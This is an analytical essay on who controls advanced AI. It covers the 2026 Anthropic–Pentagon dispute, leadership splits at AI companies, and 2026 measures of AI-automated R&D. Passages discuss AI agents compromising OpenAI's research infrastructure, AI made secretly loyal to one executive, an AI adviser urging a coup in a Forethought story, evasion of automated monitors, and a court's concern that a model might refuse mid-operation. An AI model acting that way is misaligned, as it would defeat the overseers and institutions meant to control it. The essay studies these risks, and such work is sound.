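The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) was directly about who controls the use of AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

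That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not yet account for what AI surveillance could do. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

Hegseth met him on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might instead treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the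 limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told defence contractors to stop doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic had far fewer ways to hurt the government. It could refuse to sign, criticise the decision and sue. The district court found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the model was running on a national security system, and could not directly see how the department used it. The two limits were promises in a contract that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

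The docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, from retired senior officers, and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Those employees could side with a competitor against the government without risking arrest.

The courts ruled differently because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down the broader ban. She pointed out that the department had kept negotiating with the company after blacklisting it, and was discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. Officials would probably not have done this if they had truly expected sabotage.

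On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the separate designation under the other law. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's fears were reasonable. It accepted that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, and did not require bad intent by Anthropic. The dissenting judge thought the law did require it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the majority gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to influence the model through training and updates.

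The government also has defenders outside the courts. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair concern, since a commander has to know beforehand whether a system will work. But it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to tell contractors to avoid Anthropic altogether.

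As of late November 2026, the designation upheld by the appeals court remained in force, and contractors had to keep Anthropic's products out of the military work it covers. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

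Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. Hegseth could take away its military contracts, but he did not control its investors or its other customers.

OpenAI's contracts with the department contain similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI's exact wording may leave the department more room. But if the terms are as strict as they sound, the department may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier defending them in public, which would fit Lin's finding of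 retaliation.

### Whether states would decide

Some people object that company splits are evidence about the wrong group. States have armies and police, so governments would decide who controls advanced AI, and executives would be suppliers to whoever won. A company that wanted to decide this itself would have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. That would mean overruling every government in the world, and governments would not let it.

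The Anthropic dispute gives this objection considerable support. The department valued the company's product highly, but the company still could not enforce its conditions. OpenAI accepts a similar division of roles, at least in public. It said in July that companies should help inform national security decisions, "not make them alone". If governments will make these decisions, the Politburo after Lenin is a better comparison for a future ruling group than OpenAI's board.

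The objection is weaker if it means that governments can take what they want. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its model without limits, but the administration blacklisted the company instead. Blacklisting a supplier deprives the government of that supplier's technology. Trump faced the same problem in his dispute with Musk, because cancelling SpaceX's contracts would have left the government short of rockets.

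Defenders of the argument can reply that company leaders might belong to the ruling group, like the executives on the national AI council in Hadshar's scenario. A quarrel between two such executives would be a split among rulers, and their past behaviour would be relevant.

Musk and Amodei do not yet meet the definition of members of a ruling group, so their disputes with the government, though serious, were not leadership splits within one. Trump's bill became law without Musk's agreement, and Trump could end Musk's role in the administration, but Musk could not remove Trump. Amodei was even further from being a member, since he held no office and the department had other suppliers.

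An executive could join a state's ruling group if the government depended on his company's AI, could not get anything comparable elsewhere, and could not stop him from changing or withdrawing it. None of this was true of Anthropic in 2026. A government that saw this dependence coming would also have time to respond. The appeals court has already accepted a supplier's potential influence over its model as part of the case for excluding that supplier, so an official who feared depending on one company could try to cut it off early.

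Executives might also enter the group by invitation. Musk and Luckey now help lead a Pentagon panel, but it can only make recommendations, and the official above them is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei. If people like them gained a real share of command, the history of AI companies would become more useful as evidence. Musk and Altman, for example, would join with years of distrust and a lawsuit between them. That history would still be poor evidence of how the generals and officials beside them would behave, or how anyone in the group would behave once it was no longer safe to quit.

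## What changes when staff can be replaced by AI

Altman got his job back in November 2023 largely because OpenAI could not operate without the employees who threatened to follow him to Microsoft. If AI systems had been doing those employees' work, the board could have ignored the threat. No AI company has yet had a leadership split under those conditions, so any account of how one would end is a prediction.

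### November 2023 without the staff

If AI systems had been doing the company's research and engineering that weekend, the directors could still have appointed the chief executive, and Microsoft would still have provided the money and computing. But the company could have carried on without the seven hundred employees who signed the letter threatening to leave.

If AI could have replaced OpenAI's staff, the directors would have had a better chance of winning. Nearly all the employees sided with Altman, so he would have lost the most if they had no leverage. Nadella would also have had less reason to hire him, because Altman could not have brought a research team to Microsoft.

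But Microsoft would have been more powerful. AI workers run on computers, so whoever owns the computers can stop the whole workforce at once. If Nadella had still insisted on Altman's return, the directors would probably have given in sooner than they did.

Suppose OpenAI also owns its data centres and earns enough to pay for them, so neither investors nor a supplier can put pressure on it. If the directors then dismiss Altman, the outcome depends on whose orders the AI systems obey, and on who can change their instructions or train their successors. If the systems obey whomever the board appoints, an administrator can cancel Altman's access immediately, and nobody can force the board to reinstate him. But if they obey Altman personally, he can cancel the directors' access, and any chief executive they appoint to replace him will have no control over the systems that run the company.

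The directors' best hope would then be a court. A judge could order Altman to hand over the systems and jail him if he refused. The board could probably enforce its legal right eventually, even though Altman held the passwords, provided that the AI could not protect him from the police. But a few weeks of sole control might give him time to copy the systems and take the copies elsewhere. Members of a ruling group could not count on a court to settle a dispute like this.

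The table gives the likely winner in each version.

| Who outside the boardroom has leverage | Systems obey the board's appointee | Systems obey Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, Microsoft and the courts | Altman, as in 2023 | Altman, sooner |
| Microsoft and the courts | Whichever side Microsoft prefers | Altman, unless Microsoft or a court stops him |
| The courts only | The board | Altman at first, then probably the board |
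| Nobody | The board | Altman |

Replacing staff with AI does not always favour the chief executive. OpenAI's staff helped Altman defeat the board in 2023. If AI had replaced them, the board could have dismissed him very easily, provided it controlled access to the systems. Without that access or any courts to turn to, it would have been powerless.

People planning a split would also prepare for it differently. Sutskever spent a year waiting for favourable votes on the board. In an automated company, he would also have needed to know who managed the administrator accounts, and Altman, if he suspected anything, would have wanted someone he trusted to manage them. A change in who controls those accounts might decide the outcome months before any vote and look like routine maintenance.

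### Replacing supporters, then allies

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how AI systems could come to obey one person without anyone announcing such a plan. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want it to refuse unethical orders, but managers argue that this would harm productivity, so it ends up following any legal instruction. In another, an army under competitive pressure from a foreign rival buys robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first when the two conflict.

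Fewer people would also have access to the best systems. Many employees at AI companies can use powerful models with few restrictions because they need them for research. Once AI does the research, an executive could cite security as a reason to limit that access to himself and a few colleagues. He could then order the systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Because each generation would help build the next, the government and the army could eventually buy systems that are secretly loyal to him.

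Once AI can replace staff, it could do the work of the officers and officials whom a conventional plotter has to win over, and who can desert him if he breaks his word.

A leader's allies are in danger for the same reason. Stalin purged his colleagues on the Politburo, but he had to give their jobs to other people, each of whom could in principle have turned on him. A leader with sufficiently capable AI could give those jobs to AI instead. Purges would then permanently reduce the number of possible rivals.

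The argument assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, and that armies and governments have already adopted it widely. Forethought does not claim that current systems are this capable. It expects people to press for AI that follows the law rather than its owner's wishes, especially in the army, where scrutiny would be heaviest. The scenarios show how that pressure could fail, but they don't show that it will.

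Some people who worry about the automation of AI research add that an automated company would be easier to seize. Anyone who takes over an ordinary laboratory still has to persuade its scientists to work, whereas an automated one would come with its AI workforce. This applies to governments as well as executives. When Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits, the company's engineers could have resigned or worked slowly. A government that needed only the computers would have less reason to hold back, so a chief executive who drove out all his colleagues might make his company a more attractive target.

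### Why rivalry might survive

The opposing case is that automation would not immediately give one person full control. A large AI company needs people to manage its security, data centres, training and monitoring, and several of them may be able to stop or alter its AI. For example, in July 2026, after OpenAI found that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training, and some of its most important training fell sharply. Anyone who could give such an order during a leadership split would have more leverage than hundreds of researchers.

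These people would know that automation threatened them too, which could make them act early. Suppose an ally of the leader values his position at 30. If he rebels now, he has a 40% chance of raising that to 60 and otherwise loses everything, so rebelling is worth 24 on average. He stays loyal as long as he thinks he has at least an 80% chance of keeping his position, because 80% of 30 is also 24. Once AI can do his job, his chance of winning a rebellion might fall to 5%, which makes it worth only 3. The leader could then take away nine-tenths of what the ally had, leaving him with 3, and the ally would still gain nothing by rebelling. An ally who sees this coming will rebel while he can, even on a fairly modest suspicion that he will lose his position.

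These numbers are invented, but the logic matches Luo's model, in which the opposition attacks because the ruler is about to become stronger. Hadshar's profile, *Extreme power concentration*, also warns more broadly that powerful people will fight hard to keep their power, and that having excellent AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of important institutions.

The weakness of this case is that an ally has to notice the danger in time. A leader could automate his colleagues' jobs one by one and say it was for efficiency, which would often be true. If the systems were secretly loyal to the leader, an ally might even ask one of them for advice, believing he still shared command of them until he tried to use it.

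AI could also make a group more stable. Svolik argues that dictators and their allies come into conflict because no higher authority can enforce their promises to each other. AI systems that refused any order to remove a member without the others' consent might partly enforce those promises. Forethought recommends a similar rule for governments, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. But companies replace their AI systems every few months, and whoever trains the next version could drop the refusal rule. The members would have to keep checking that person's work, using their own experts or AI they had reason to trust.

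### Whether a split can come too late

The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can still fight once one person commands the systems. If the others have no systems, troops or staff of their own, their discontent no longer threatens him. Rivalry can limit his power only if it breaks out before he takes command and leaves command more widely shared than before. An early split could also concentrate command by removing the people who would have objected later.

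Leadership splits in AI companies have, on a small scale, both spread control over AI and removed opponents from power. Amodei's group left OpenAI and built a second company with its own models, which made it harder for anyone at OpenAI to control all of the most advanced AI. The attempt to dismiss Altman ended with three of his four opponents off the board. The outcomes differed largely because Amodei's group could build elsewhere, while the directors were fighting over a single company.

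Fear of a split could also lead someone to take sole control. In a fictional story from Forethought, Nathan Reeves runs a national AI project in 2030 and has replaced its researchers with AI that answers only to him. He worries that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. His AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and he eventually uses the army's robots to surround the White House. Reeves has real rivals, and he acts because he wants to stop them. The story isn't evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that rivalry can motivate a coup as well as obstruct one.

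Leaving to found a rival lab works as a check only while the people who leave can catch up. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, and thinks the first one to automate its research might pull far ahead. A rival lab founded after that could have plenty of money and talented staff and still not threaten the leader. So the value of early splits depends on how soon companies stop needing the people who might leave.

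### How much the companies still need their staff

In September 2026, Anthropic published a direct measure of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" work at AL4, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its R&D at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, which implies that roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where Claude does large portions of the work under close human direction.

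By definition, a person supervises all of the work counted in the 26%, so the figure does not mean that Anthropic could manage without a quarter of its researchers. The figure is also uncertain. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky.

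OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring dependence on staff. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have taken to do the tasks that researchers gave to agents, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By mid-August the research organisation was running about three agent-workdays for every day of human work, but very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still chose the priorities and decided which systems to scale up, pause or release.

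OpenAI's figure may understate how much the company needs its staff, because it omits work that researchers never gave to an agent, which is presumably the work agents do worst. It may also overstate that need, because an intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to rescuing a failing task, and one supervisor might be enough for dozens of agents. The agents clearly needed help, but it is hard to tell how many people were needed to provide it.

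More recently, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it would soon do more on its own. In a post summarising the finding, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI could not yet make the most important contributions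 to training a model by itself.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. Those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered without much effort and faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

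Even so, the gap between 12 and 2 is informative about staff. Suppose that AI makes one part of the work 12 times faster, leaves the rest unchanged, and doubles the overall pace. The faster part must then have been about 55% of the original work. The other 45% now takes up about 91% of the time. If people do most of that remainder, the company depends on them more than ever for its speed, although it might need fewer of them. OpenAI expects the same pattern, with the tasks that are hardest to automate becoming the main bottlenecks. (Some of the remainder is probably waiting for computers, which gives leverage to suppliers and not to staff.)

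METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes headcount and records attributing progress to particular employees. Those records would come closest to showing whose departure could hurt Anthropic. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration of its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

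None of these measures shows what would happen if most of the staff walked out. In 2026 the agents would presumably have kept working for a while, but many of the longer tasks would have gone wrong and nobody would have been there to assign new ones. A company could roughly estimate the effect by comparing how much useful research its agents complete during holidays, when nearly everyone is away, with how much they complete in normal weeks.

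Staff restrain a leader by threatening to leave and by noticing what he does, and the second restraint may be weakening faster. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitors checked all their actions and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but only about 50 of the most serious cases a week went to people. Employees also see agents' work in their own jobs, so reviewing those cases is not the only human oversight. But an executive who could change what the monitors look for would have far fewer people to hide from than in a company where colleagues read one another's code. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If the company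 cannot easily remove these evaluators, they might notice some of what staff no longer see.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the day of publication. By September the number had reached 1,386, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum.

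More people signed this letter than the one that brought Altman back, but it was a much weaker use of leverage. In 2023 nearly everyone at one company threatened to leave unless four directors met their demands, which the directors had the power to do. The 2026 signatories were a minority of staff across four companies, and they asked a government to act.

Dario Amodei also signed the letter, so the Anthropic employees who signed were not opposing their chief executive, and their signatures cannot show whether they could restrain him. The letter is better evidence about the other companies, where people publicly called for limits on work their employers were racing to do.

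The letter has had little visible effect on the pace of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier rate in the months after the letter. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer, but it attributed the pause to its agents' security breach. In September Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, but he had already signed the letter in July, so the staff may not have persuaded him. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with him. The companies' failure to slow down does not prove that staff have lost their leverage, because the signatories asked for government action and have not really tried to use that leverage.

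The researchers who signed the letter probably still have some leverage. The 2026 measures suggest that a company would suffer badly if most of its researchers left together, and competitors have offered individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. The letter also solved part of the coordination problem that makes mass resignations rare, because each signatory now knows of more than a thousand others with similar worries. But if they are willing to threaten to leave, the threat will be more effective now than after another year of automation, when AI can do more of their work.

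Staff who wanted to stop one person from gaining sole command of the AI would need to demand more than slower research, because a company can slow its research and still let its chief executive give the AI secret orders. They could insist that no executive may change the systems' instructions alone, and that people outside the chief executive's control keep a record of every change.
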